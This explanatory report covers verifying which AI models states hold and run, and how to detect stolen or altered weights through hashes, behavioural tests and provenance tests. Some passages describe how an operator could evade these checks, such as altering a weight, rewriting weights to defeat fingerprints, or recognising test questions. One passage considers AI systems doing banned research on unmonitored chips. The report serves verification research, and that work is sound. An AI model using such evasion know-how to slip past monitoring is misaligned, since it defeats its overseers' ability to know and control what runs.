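# Declared model inventories and deployment monitoring as alternatives to training-run verification

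## What is a declared model inventory, and what does training-run verification leave out?

In a declared model inventory, a company or state tells an inspector which trained AI models it holds, where it keeps them and which ones it runs. Deployment monitoring supplements the inventory with continuing checks on which models are actually running and on which machines, including models used only internally. Both belong to AI verification, which tries to let one party confirm what another does with AI. Most work in that field aims to confirm that nobody trains a model beyond agreed limits. But a state that steals, buys or copies a trained model has done no training for an inspector to find.

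### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer starts from more or less arbitrary values, runs large amounts of text or other data through the model, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, over thousands or millions of steps. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, which anyone with the file and enough chips can do.

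A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte (TB). That fits on a single disk, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), prices a 2 TB drive at $90. To run the model, an operator has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the eight in a standard server hold 1,128 GB.

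Models of this size exist. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a widely used inference program, covers a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that comes at one byte per weight. Eight chips are a tight fit because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the guide recommends at least sixteen for long inputs. Later versions need fewer chips. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, explains how to run a successor of the same size on one eight-chip server. In July 2026, AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on eight of its own chips. Moonshot had compressed that model to a little over half a byte per weight, or about 1.56 TB in total.

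Training a model takes at least a thousand times as many chips as running one copy of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, projected that training a trillion-weight model would take 1.47 million chip-days on NVIDIA's H100. Spread over three months, that is about 16,000 chips running constantly at their full rated speed. Real clusters fall well short of that speed, so tens of thousands of chips is more realistic. (Models like Kimi K2, which use only a small part of their weights for any one word, take less computation to train than Shavit projected.) Serving millions of customers takes many copies and many chips, but a state that wants a model for a few dozen engineers needs far fewer, and Baker and colleagues concede it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

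### What training-run verification checks

Verification began with training because of the size of that footprint. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons. Chips are physical, inspectors can count them, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Existing law follows the same logic. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main rules that set a threshold in computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither attaches any duty to inference.

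The field of training-run verification largely starts with Shavit's paper. He imagines an operator who would break a rule on training only if it could still appear compliant, and asks what a verifier would need to catch it. His answer has three parts.

Low-level software on each chip, which the operator cannot replace, interrupts the work at random moments to save a copy of the weights the chip holds. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a slice of the weights. The software also computes a hash, a short string that fixes the content of the copy without revealing it, and stores the hash where the operator cannot alter it. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in innocent weights just before the software saved each copy.

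At the data centre, the operator keeps a transcript of every training run, recording the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. For each snapshot of the weights, the operator must produce the transcript of the training that led to it. The verifier then checks that this training would have produced those weights, without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original. If the transcript passes, the verifier learns how much computation went into the model and what data it was trained on.

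The verifier tracks who owns each chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up an unrecorded stock. Inspectors visit a random sample of the chips, match serial numbers, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The verifier needs to inspect only a small sample of chips. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip carries an incriminating snapshot. To catch the operator with probability p, the verifier must inspect at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) chips. Suppose the limit is the compute used in Shavit's trillion-weight run, and an operator uses twice that. Snapshots from before the limit don't show a violation, since the operator might have stopped there. If the operator does the second half in thirty days, it needs about 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of a world stock of ten million. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least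 one in the month, so q is about 0.47%. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier has to inspect about 490 chips a month, or about 6,000 a year. Shavit estimates that monitoring the world for runs of 10^25 operations and above would take a body about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities.

If every part of the system worked, it would establish that no large group of tracked chips had trained a model against the rules. Shavit acknowledges weak points, including the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, many without the security features the system needs. Once a model exists, he writes, its weights "may from then on be copied undetectably", and preventing their spread is beyond the scope of his work.

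Suppose state A trains a model within the agreed limits and under inspection, and state B's intelligence service copies the file. A's transcripts match its snapshots. B's chips have trained nothing, so B has no transcript to produce. The verifier correctly finds that both states comply with the rule it is checking. The same holds if A sells the model to B or gives it to B as an ally, if B downloads weights that a company has published, or if B trained the model itself before inspections began. Requiring advance notice would not help either. The UN board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large run, and cloud providers confirm the notice before granting access to chips, but B would have no run to report.

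Shavit mentions in a footnote that chips doing inference could also take snapshots. B would then have to produce a transcript for weights it never trained, which it could not do unless its spies had also copied A's records. This idea is promising and already amounts to a kind of deployment monitoring, but random sampling is unlikely to catch a small deployment. Inspecting 6,000 chips a year out of ten million catches a run on 49,000 chips with high probability, but the chance of inspecting even one chip of a particular eight-chip server is about 0.5% a year.

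### Holding a model and running it

Under an inventory, a party must declare any model it has, however it got the model. A basic entry would include a commitment (a hash of the weights file, which the operator submits in advance), where the operator keeps copies, and any clusters on which it runs them. Operators already keep most of this information for their own purposes.

A verifier can see much more of a running model than of a stored one. A model that nobody runs is just a file on a drive and draws no power. Baker and colleagues compare the resources that go into AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. They build verification around chips because chips have a relatively large footprint, while stored data and algorithms have a small one. A running model occupies chips for as long as it runs, and its users have to send it inputs and receive its outputs,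 which gives deployment monitoring something to observe. Monitoring can't detect a stored model, so there the inventory relies on the operator's word, backed by whatever whistleblowers or spies turn up.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that to verify anything about how a model is used, the verifier must know of every running copy, and the agreed oversight must be applied to each one. They think the most promising way to know of every copy is to keep the weights inside a few closely watched data centres, with security strong enough to hold even against the country that operates them. They rate this as moderately feasible and one to five years away. The alternative is to restrict what most of the world's chips may run, and its difficulty depends on how many chips the model needs. They call it very difficult even for a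 model that needs more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware. An eight-chip model falls between those cases, closer to the consumer-hardware one.

A verifier can query a public chatbot, but Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would miss a disinformation operation, a hacking campaign or a risky research project that runs a model privately. Scher and Thiergart also expect secret internal systems to be harder to track than public ones, and they single out AI development and cyber operations as uses that might leave few outward signs.

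Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms for the inference stage into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that fifteen already have commercial components in production. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement (a second rater scored seven of the twenty), but the pattern is what one would expect of tools built for cloud providers to watch their customers, because when a model is stolen, the party under suspicion runs the computers.

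### Correctness, completeness and RAND's four checks

The IAEA calls a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing that the operator should have declared. Suppose a state lists models M1 and M2 and reports that M1 runs at a certain data centre. If M2 is running there instead, the declaration is incorrect. If every line is true but the state also has M3, which it copied from a rival, the declaration is correct but incomplete. Theft leads to incomplete declarations, and checking the listed entries will not reveal what is missing.

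Baker and colleagues started from this pair and broke it down further, into four checks that together cover large-scale use of AI chips. The operator declares which clusters it owns and what it does with them, and the verifier works through the following:

| Check | What the verifier confirms | Does an inventory need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The operator really did the computing work it declared, as it described it | Yes: otherwise the listed model may not be the one on the chips |
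| 1.B | That work follows the rules | Only if the rules say which models a party may hold or run |
| 2.A | The declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared | Yes: otherwise an unlisted model could run on known chips |
| 2.B | The operator has no hidden clusters | Yes, and down to a much smaller size than for training |

If all four hold, then all large-scale use of AI chips complies with the rules. An operator who wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Other work has adopted this division. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for recording the traffic in and out of a data centre, addresses 1.A and 2.A and leaves 1.B to others.

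Some agreements would need fewer checks. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how many chips a state owns needs only 2.B, and a company's promise to run the model it advertises needs only 1.A. An inventory needs 1.A and both checks for undeclared work, because it is supposed to be complete. To check a rule on deployment, the verifier need not examine the training itself if it can establish how many chips are doing training and confirm that they are doing nothing else.

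Whether an inventory needs 1.B depends on the agreement. If the aim is only to let each side know what the other has, an honest list is enough. An allowlist, which permits only the listed models to run, requires the verifier to compare each declared model with the list. A ban on stolen models requires more, since the verifier must know whose model it is examining, which may mean knowing about the theft. Checking a model's origin is not enough on its own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts for inference work that could link a running model to a training run the verifier had approved, but a stolen copy of a lawfully trained model could pass that test.

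The four checks also have a lower limit. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for months, partly to exclude small computing centres and home computers. A single eight-chip server is far below that threshold, and a file that nobody runs uses no chips, so an operator could pass all four checks while holding an unlisted model. Baker and colleagues think that two of their proposed methods, security features inside the chips and taps on the network between them, might extend to small deployments. Power meters and similar sensors probably would not, because a small deployment could fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers may not help much either, because so few people need to know about a small deployment.

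## Who has proposed checking models rather than training runs?

China, the European Union and New York State have laws under which companies file information about their AI with a government. The resulting registers are the closest thing to a declared model inventory that exists, although the laws were written to regulate companies that sell AI. Researchers who work on international agreements have gone further, and one has proposed that rival states let only approved models run.

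### Registers that exist in law

Since March 2022, China has required online services that can shape public opinion to file their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of launch. The filing gives the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Measures adopted in 2023 extended the duty to chatbots and other generative AI services that can shape public opinion, and added a security assessment. Regulators may inspect a service, and its provider must then explain the training data and the algorithm. The duty to file does not depend on training compute. The 2023 measures apply only to services that the public in China can use, so a model that a company or laboratory uses only internally needs no filing.

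The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. Models usually qualify because of their training compute, but the Commission can add one on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Developers must also keep technical documentation, and the Commission may evaluate a model itself. Ansari cites legal analysis finding that the Act covers most models a company uses internally, but adds that the duties remain undeveloped at the inference stage. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are probably the main reasons a state would steal a model.

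New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, registers developers rather than models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so training compute again determines who must file.

None of these laws sets up routine checks of filings against what a company's computers are running. They also require filings only from those who develop a model or offer it to the public, so an intelligence service that copied a rival's weights and ran them in secret would not have to file anything.

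*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), the fullest early proposal for a register of models, has the same limits. It argues that national governments should keep a database of frontier models, as they do for other risky products. The EU, for instance, registers chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, and American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must disclose who has access to the pathogens and accept inspections. A developer would file an entry before releasing a model to the public, then confirm or update it twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, architecture, training compute, training data, test results and security measures. Registration would not be a licence, and the paper sets the threshold for inclusion above the models of 2024 to cover the next generation.

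Customers would do much of the checking in this scheme. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to confirm that it was registered, and a developer that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of its turnover. This gives a company that needs buyers a good reason to register, but not a state that runs a copied model for its own engineers, since it has no customers or turnover.

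The fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend don't include a fingerprint of the weights, but a 2025 University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a registry that would. It would store each model's fingerprint alongside its creator, its test results and the total compute used to make it, including the compute for any earlier models that went into it. A verifier could then use the fingerprint to recognise the model on someone else's computers. The report covers the registry only in a short appendix and leaves open where it would be kept and how it would be built.

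### Two conditions for governing inference

Early work on international verification mostly left out deployed models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists detecting unauthorised deployment as a topic for future work and suggests that hardware-based licences might detect unapproved inference code.

Later that year, Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, addressed the problem with their two conditions, that the verifier knows of every running copy and that each known copy has the agreed oversight. The first condition is harder to meet when a model has been stolen, because inspecting the owner's copy reveals nothing about the thief's.

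Besides keeping the weights inside a few closely watched data centres, Scher and Thiergart mention two other ways to meet the first condition. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, which works only if those chips are secure. More speculatively, a small part of the model, such as one layer, could run in a central monitored facility while the rest ran anywhere. Nobody could then use the model without contacting that facility, provided the centrally run part was very difficult to reproduce.

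None of these methods depends on detecting a theft, because they aim to prevent the weights from being stolen or to make stolen weights useless. But they have to be in place before a theft. They do nothing about weights that a state has already copied or a developer has published.

For the second condition, Scher and Thiergart suggest automatic filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A data centre that both sides trust could later re-run a sample of requests to check the filters' reports. They think such filters could be ready in one or two years, but expect it to be hard to verify that an uncooperative operator is running them properly. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower schemes and staff interviews, which need no new technology, as highly feasible within a year.

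### Which international agreements would cover deployed models?

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify an example of each, both today and after five years of serious preparation. Three of the families deal directly with finished models.

| Family | How it concerns deployed models | Verifiable today? | After five years' work? |
|---|---|---|---|
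| Transfer knowledge | Not directly | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources | One state gives another a finished model, or remote access to one | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources | Only indirectly, through joint projects | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | States detect dangerous AI systems and respond | No | Maybe |
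| Regulate | Shared rules on what models may run and how | No | Yes for data centres; limited for weapons |

The "transfer resources" rating comes from an example about sharing chips. Harack and colleagues consider a finished model much more complicated to transfer securely than resources such as money. The receiving state would have to show that it controlled the staff, data centres and networks with access to the file, and the sender might have to provide evidence about how it trained the model. Such a lawful transfer would require the recipient to provide most of what an inventory would require from everyone.

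The "regulate" family is the closest to a declared inventory. Its basic document is an inference plan, in which an operator sets out everything needed to run a particular model repeatably. A full plan might limit topics, users and computing time. Harack and colleagues point out that a much shorter plan could still be useful. One that gave only the model's fingerprint and the identity of the hardware could support a rule that data centres may run only models that have passed a check on their training. The verifier could check the plan against the hardware before or while the model runs, or afterwards from records.

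They favour building agreements on declarations because inspectors then need only find something that doesn't match the declaration, rather than work out from scratch what a state is doing and whether it breaks the rules.

All this applies only to computers inside the scheme. Harack and colleagues say that controlling the weights or the inference hardware proves nothing about chips elsewhere. They consider a strict rule under which governed hardware would refuse to run any unknown model and states would tightly control the location of every copy. They like the rule's simplicity but doubt it is practical when so many people use models with published weights.

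### An allowlist for rival states

The proposal closest to an inventory between hostile states is a working draft from MIRI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, imagines an agreement between governments such as those of the United States and China. The draft lists some example rules, and two of them concern what an inventory would hold:

- Developers would report every AI system during and after training. They would submit a commitment to each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and to the training data, and these would go to at least one independent body. They would do the same for the surrounding software that turns a model into a working product.
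- No system could run until it was on an allowlist, even if only its developer used it. To get on the list, it might have to pass a standard set of tests.

A third rule would ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, whichever model an operator used.

To check compliance, devices on the data centre's network would record the traffic in and out of groups of AI chips, and the verifier would receive only hashes of it. The verifier could pick records at random and require the operator to open them in a secure room on site. Computers trusted by each side would check the records there and release only an agreed result. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing chips, to cost less than 10% of the hardware it watches and ideally less than 1%, and to be installable within weeks or months.

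The scheme has to be this detailed because Cankaya treats an approved model put to a banned use as the hardest violation to catch. Cankaya argues in the draft that a system that could catch this could also detect an unapproved model. Cankaya assumes that the operator is a government acting together with all its companies, but that it wants to avoid being caught. The checks therefore have to make the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, larger than the expected gain from cheating, but they don't have to make cheating impossible.

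If state B runs a stolen model in a data centre that this system monitors, the reporting rule does not catch it, because B has trained nothing. The allowlist catches it if the model was never approved. But the draft's rules approve a system without specifying who may hold it, so an exact copy of a model that A had already put on the list would pass. To close that gap, the list would also have to name the parties entitled to run each model. A's commitments could then help, because the body holding them could match the weights on B's chips to A's entry even if A did not know about the theft. This works only if the weights have not been altered and B runs them where the verifier can inspect them.

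### Inference first, or training and research first?

In the online discussion of the draft, Cankaya suggested that states start by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Part of the reason is practical. A monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips for inference, but training may require one as large as the whole cluster, or else monitoring devices that capture far more traffic. It is also easier to re-run a single answer than a slice of a training run, in which each step depends on the ones before.

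Cankaya also argues that broad totals, such as the compute used to train a model or the share of chips doing inference, reveal too little about hidden development or deployment. Ansari argues that even an accurate training total can mislead, because a developer can stay under a training threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of others, expanding a smaller one or spending more compute on each answer. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might reach a capability that would normally take 10^26 by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer, and a rule based only on training would miss it.

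Several people who commented on the draft disagreed with its priorities. One argued that exact re-running would burden everyone so much that serious work would move to computers outside the scheme, but later accepted that the burden was lighter for inference than for training. Another wanted to begin with a simple, coarse check that uses data cloud providers already collect to sort work into training, inference and possible training, with possible training prompting an inspection. Others worried that AI inspectors judging whether a use is acceptable would often be wrong, and that a cheat could hide among their false alarms. That objection is strong against a list of banned uses. It is weaker against an allowlist of models, because whether a model is on the list has a definite answer, although deciding which models belong there still takes judgement.

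Harack and colleagues give the main argument for starting with training, although they don't present it as a recommendation. They think deployment is generally harder to regulate than development. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and the same request can be legitimate or harmful depending on who makes it. Checking use exposes more private and military information. A small amount of use might be enough to help make a weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large share of it. Theft raises a similar problem, because a state might get what it wants from a stolen model in a few days. Most methods for proving that a model produced a given answer run many times slower than the model itself. But these are mostly difficulties in judging what people do with a model, and an inventory only needs to establish which model is running.

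In another MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) makes the case for putting research first. He starts from a proposed international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, under which companies could keep serving existing models but could not carry out large training runs or research likely to advance the frontier. Scher argues that limiting compute would not be enough, because better algorithms and data would let developers do more with the chips they had. The research is also hard to see. He cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide.

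Scher looks beyond chips to 28 mechanisms, including whistleblowers, search warrants, resident auditors and automatic code review. One is to restrict chips to running approved models. He leans towards an allowlist because testers can't reliably show that an unlisted model is incapable of prohibited research. He also sees serious obstacles. Chip makers' hardware and software are proprietary, which makes it difficult for a chip to attest to which model it is running, and the nearest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record.

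The dispute narrows once AI systems can do the research themselves. Scher expects them to take over a large share of it, perhaps before any agreement is in force. An operator with a capable enough model and some unmonitored chips could then continue the prohibited work by running the model, with no human researchers who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers. A halt on research would then also require control of inference and protection against theft, and Scher concedes that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Cankaya, asked about them in the same online discussion, agreed that they were very important but left them out of the draft.

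For stolen models, the argument for inference first is stronger. A halt on training or research limits how much better models get, but a state could still use any model it had copied beforehand. A halt may even make theft more attractive, since copying would become one of the few ways to catch up.

### How close anyone has come to a full inventory

Nobody in this literature has drafted a complete model inventory for states. Cankaya's draft has commitments and an allowlist, but its reporting rule applies to training and doesn't require a state to list models it obtained in other ways. Harack and colleagues describe the registry and the inference plan separately. Scher and Thiergart require knowledge of all running copies but don't design a form for states to declare them. Baker and colleagues explain that the pieces might fit together because, whatever the rule, much of the work is identifying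 which models, data and code an operator used so that the verifier can test them.

A complete draft would have to settle several questions that these proposals leave open. It would need to set a threshold for which models count and say whether every fine-tuned version needs its own entry, whether states must list stored copies as well as running ones, and how quickly they must report a model they have bought, downloaded or received from an ally. It would also need to decide how to treat published weights, which thousands of people may hold. Stolen models would be the hardest to cover, because a state that declared one would be admitting the theft.

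## When do two sets of weights count as the same model?

An inventory lists models, so it needs a rule for what counts as one model. Under the strictest rule, a model is a single weights file, identified by its hash. Anyone can apply this rule without judgement, but a state that copied a rival's file could get round it by changing a single weight. Looser rules based on how a model behaves or which model it came from can catch altered copies, but they sometimes give the wrong answer.

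### How a hash identifies a file

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string. It mixes the file into a running value block by block, so changing one weight changes every later value and about half of the final bits. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same hash, or to reconstruct a file from its hash.

A hash can therefore serve as the commitment in an inventory entry. If the verifier later gets to read the file, perhaps in a secure room on the operator's premises, it computes the hash again. A match with the declared hash shows that the operator has not swapped the file since declaring the model.

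But a hash doesn't show how similar two files are. If two copies of a trillion-weight model differ in one weight, their hashes look as unrelated as those of two different models. Harmless changes also break the match. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing the ancestry of published models, mentions that a common program for converting models between file formats rearranges some rows of weights in Llama-family models. The model works as before, but its file has a new hash. An agreement would have to set a standard order and number format for the weights before anyone computed a hash. It could also require a separate hash for each layer, so that a stolen copy with only a few altered layers would still match on the others.

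Operators can also modify a model without changing its main file. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) often produces a small add-on called an adapter, which the software applies when the model runs. An inventory entry would need hashes for the adapters too.

### Identical files, similar behaviour and shared descent

A hash settles whether two files are identical. Whether two models behave alike, and whether one descends from the other, are separate questions, and the answers come apart in several common cases:

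- A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory.
- A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that people fine-tuned from the same original.
- A distilled model is a new model that a developer trains to imitate another model's outputs.
- A developer can also train a model afresh, using the same design and data as an existing model but starting from new random weights.

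| Case | Same hash? | Does it behave like the original? | Do the weights show descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes, if the operator runs it with the same settings | Yes |
| Quantised copy | No | Nearly, but tests can often detect the difference | Yes |
| Fine-tuned copy | No | Similar enough for descent tests to find most parents | Yes, unless the changes are very large |
| Merged model | No | Probably resembles each parent in part | Yes, if the verifier has the parents to compare |
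| Distilled model | No | May resemble the model it imitates | No |
| Trained afresh | No | May resemble the original closely | No |

Researchers choose the rule that suits their purpose. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) identifies a model by its family and its number of weights, so a quantised copy counts as the same model. Tests that protect paying customers often count that copy as a substitute, because the customer gets different answers.

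For finding stolen models, it matters most whether one set of weights was derived from the other. A quantised or lightly fine-tuned copy keeps most of the original's value. Distillation and fresh training leave no trace of the original in the weights, but both require a training run, which training-run verification might find. Distillation is more worrying because it may need a much smaller run than the original did.

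### Testing behaviour through an interface

Most behavioural tests were developed for customers who buy access to a named model through an API. These customers see only the answers, so they cannot directly check whether the company has substituted a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this problem as a statistical comparison of two samples of text.

Their test sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If A is the average of that count, P the trusted copy and Q the service, the test statistic is

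A(P,P) + A(Q,Q) − 2A(P,Q).

If the two models are the same, the service's answers agree with the trusted copy's answers about as often as the trusted copy's answers agree with one another, so the test result is close to zero. The test flags the service when the result exceeds a threshold that identical models would exceed by chance 5% of the time.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test caught quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also caught a model fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples more than half the time. It caught a swap to a different model every time, except when both models came from the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Some of the 11 differed more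 from the original than a completely different model would have, so a large difference in behaviour does not show that the operator is running another model.

Later tests needed less access or caught more. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the verifier asks the service each question only once, which makes an inspection harder to recognise. It then ranks the answer among many that it generates from its own copy of the model. The test in *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to give consistent answers that differ from those of other models. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine models.

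These results overstated how well the tests work, because most of the tests assumed that an honest operator always runs a model the same way. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six published tests on an honest service running Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched off or standing instructions added. Every test wrongly flagged at least one configuration. Gao and colleagues' test flagged the model every time its reasoning was off, and the KBF test flagged one ordinary reasoning setting in 67.5% of trials.

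When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the amount of evidence raised the false-alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. A second test will usually clear up a false alarm caused by chance, but these came from a real difference in behaviour, which more evidence made easier to detect. In their measurements, changing the settings altered the model's behaviour more than quantising it or lightly editing its weights did.

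Their solution is to include the permitted configurations in the claim. The verifier collects reference answers in each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut false alarms from 68.6% to 1.4%. The method relies on the operator listing its configurations in advance, so an inventory entry would need to include them.

This also casts doubt on a figure cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), from an audit in which 45.83% of services advertising leading models failed an identity check. The audit used one of the six tests that Lu and colleagues examined, so some of those services may have been running the right model with unusual settings. But the audit also found large gaps in quality, which suggests that many were not running the model they advertised.

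An operator might also run the declared model for most requests and an undeclared one for the rest. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this. It measures how improbable each answer would be if the declared model had written it, corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the remaining outliers. With 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test, adjusted to allow for the same range of honest settings, never caught the substitution. The new test was less reliable against an earlier release of the same model, served by its own developer, which is the kind of substitute an operator might want to hide. It caught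 that release in 42% of trials when the requests fixed the settings and asked for short answers, but never when they used the service's default settings and allowed longer answers.

*AgentProv* (2026) tests which tools a model chooses when several would do the same job. An operator that recognises the test questions and knows how the genuine model answers them can reproduce those answers exactly, so the test detects no difference. The operator can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen, so a verifier would have to keep writing new ones that look like ordinary use.

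All these tests require the verifier to query the model and to have access to the genuine model, or a trusted service running it, for comparison. They suit a declared model whose original is available, but not a model that a state runs in secret, because the verifier cannot query it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A thief has reason to fine-tune a stolen model, because fine-tuning changes its hash. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for similarities that remain after fine-tuning. The test gives the suspected parent and child thousands of random prompts and records how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test measures how often the child agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models. It reports descent only if the child agrees with the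 suspected parent significantly more often than with any control.

The researchers tried this on more than 600 published models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the real links, and 90–95% of the links it reported were real. When the researchers already suspected a particular parent, nearly all the reported links were real. That result is more relevant if a state names the model it thinks a rival has copied.

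The test's weak point is the choice of controls. Two medical models may agree with each other more than either agrees with a general chatbot, simply because they learned from similar data. On the more varied of the two benchmarks, the share of correct reports fell below 10% with only four randomly chosen controls. Comparable controls would be scarcer for a frontier model, since few developers make one and most don't publish the weights. Adding prompts helps only up to a point, after which the test starts to pick up resemblances unrelated to descent. The models in the study were small, with at most four billion weights, and the researchers did not test attempts to hide a model's origin.

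### Comparing the weights directly

A verifier that can read both weight files has much stronger evidence. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the fine-tuned model's weights still point in nearly the same direction as the original's. Models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples each block of weights at positions set by a fixed rule, so it compares the same positions in every model of the same shape. It then calculates how closely the samples from two models line up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons to estimate the probability that one model descends from the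 other.

Two independent researchers tested the tool on 13 published models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached the 90% threshold for reporting a match. The test was small and the makers were not hiding anything, so it shows only that the method works in easy cases. The tool was less reliable at labelling how a model was derived, but this matters less for an inventory than finding the right parent. It classed one very lightly fine-tuned model as a quantised copy, and it can't distinguish very light fine-tuning from quantisation at 4 bits or fewer.

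The same samples can reveal the ingredients of a merged model. Most methods of merging take a weighted average, so if x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from the parents and y is the sample from the merged model,

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the shares α add up to 1.

Solving for the shares recovers the proportions in which the parent models were merged. For one model merged in proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method only works if the verifier's candidates include the real parents. Otherwise, it can produce plausible but meaningless shares.

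Deliberate alteration is harder to deal with, because an operator can rewrite a model into different numbers that compute the same outputs. This defeats three of the tool's four comparisons. The fourth compares the overall structure of each block of weights, which survives this rewriting. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the same kind of structure and finds that cruder summaries of the weights often fail to separate one line of models from another. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have beaten fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim to catch an operator that retrains a model heavily. A match would therefore be strong evidence that a state had copied a model, but the lack of a match would be little evidence that it had not.

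In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a statistic computed from the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same statistic for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. To settle a similar dispute, two governments would probably need to agree on the test, its threshold and who runs it before either accused the other.

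An owner could prepare for theft by hiding a mark in the weights. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for models of up to 15 billion weights that run on phones and similar devices. The mark survives compression to 8 or 4 bits, whereas a file hash would change. A secure part of the device checks randomly chosen layers and blocks any model without the mark. But the scheme assumes that the device's operating system can be trusted, and a state running a stolen model would control the operating system.

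### What an inventory entry would contain

These tests suggest what an entry should record beyond the hash.

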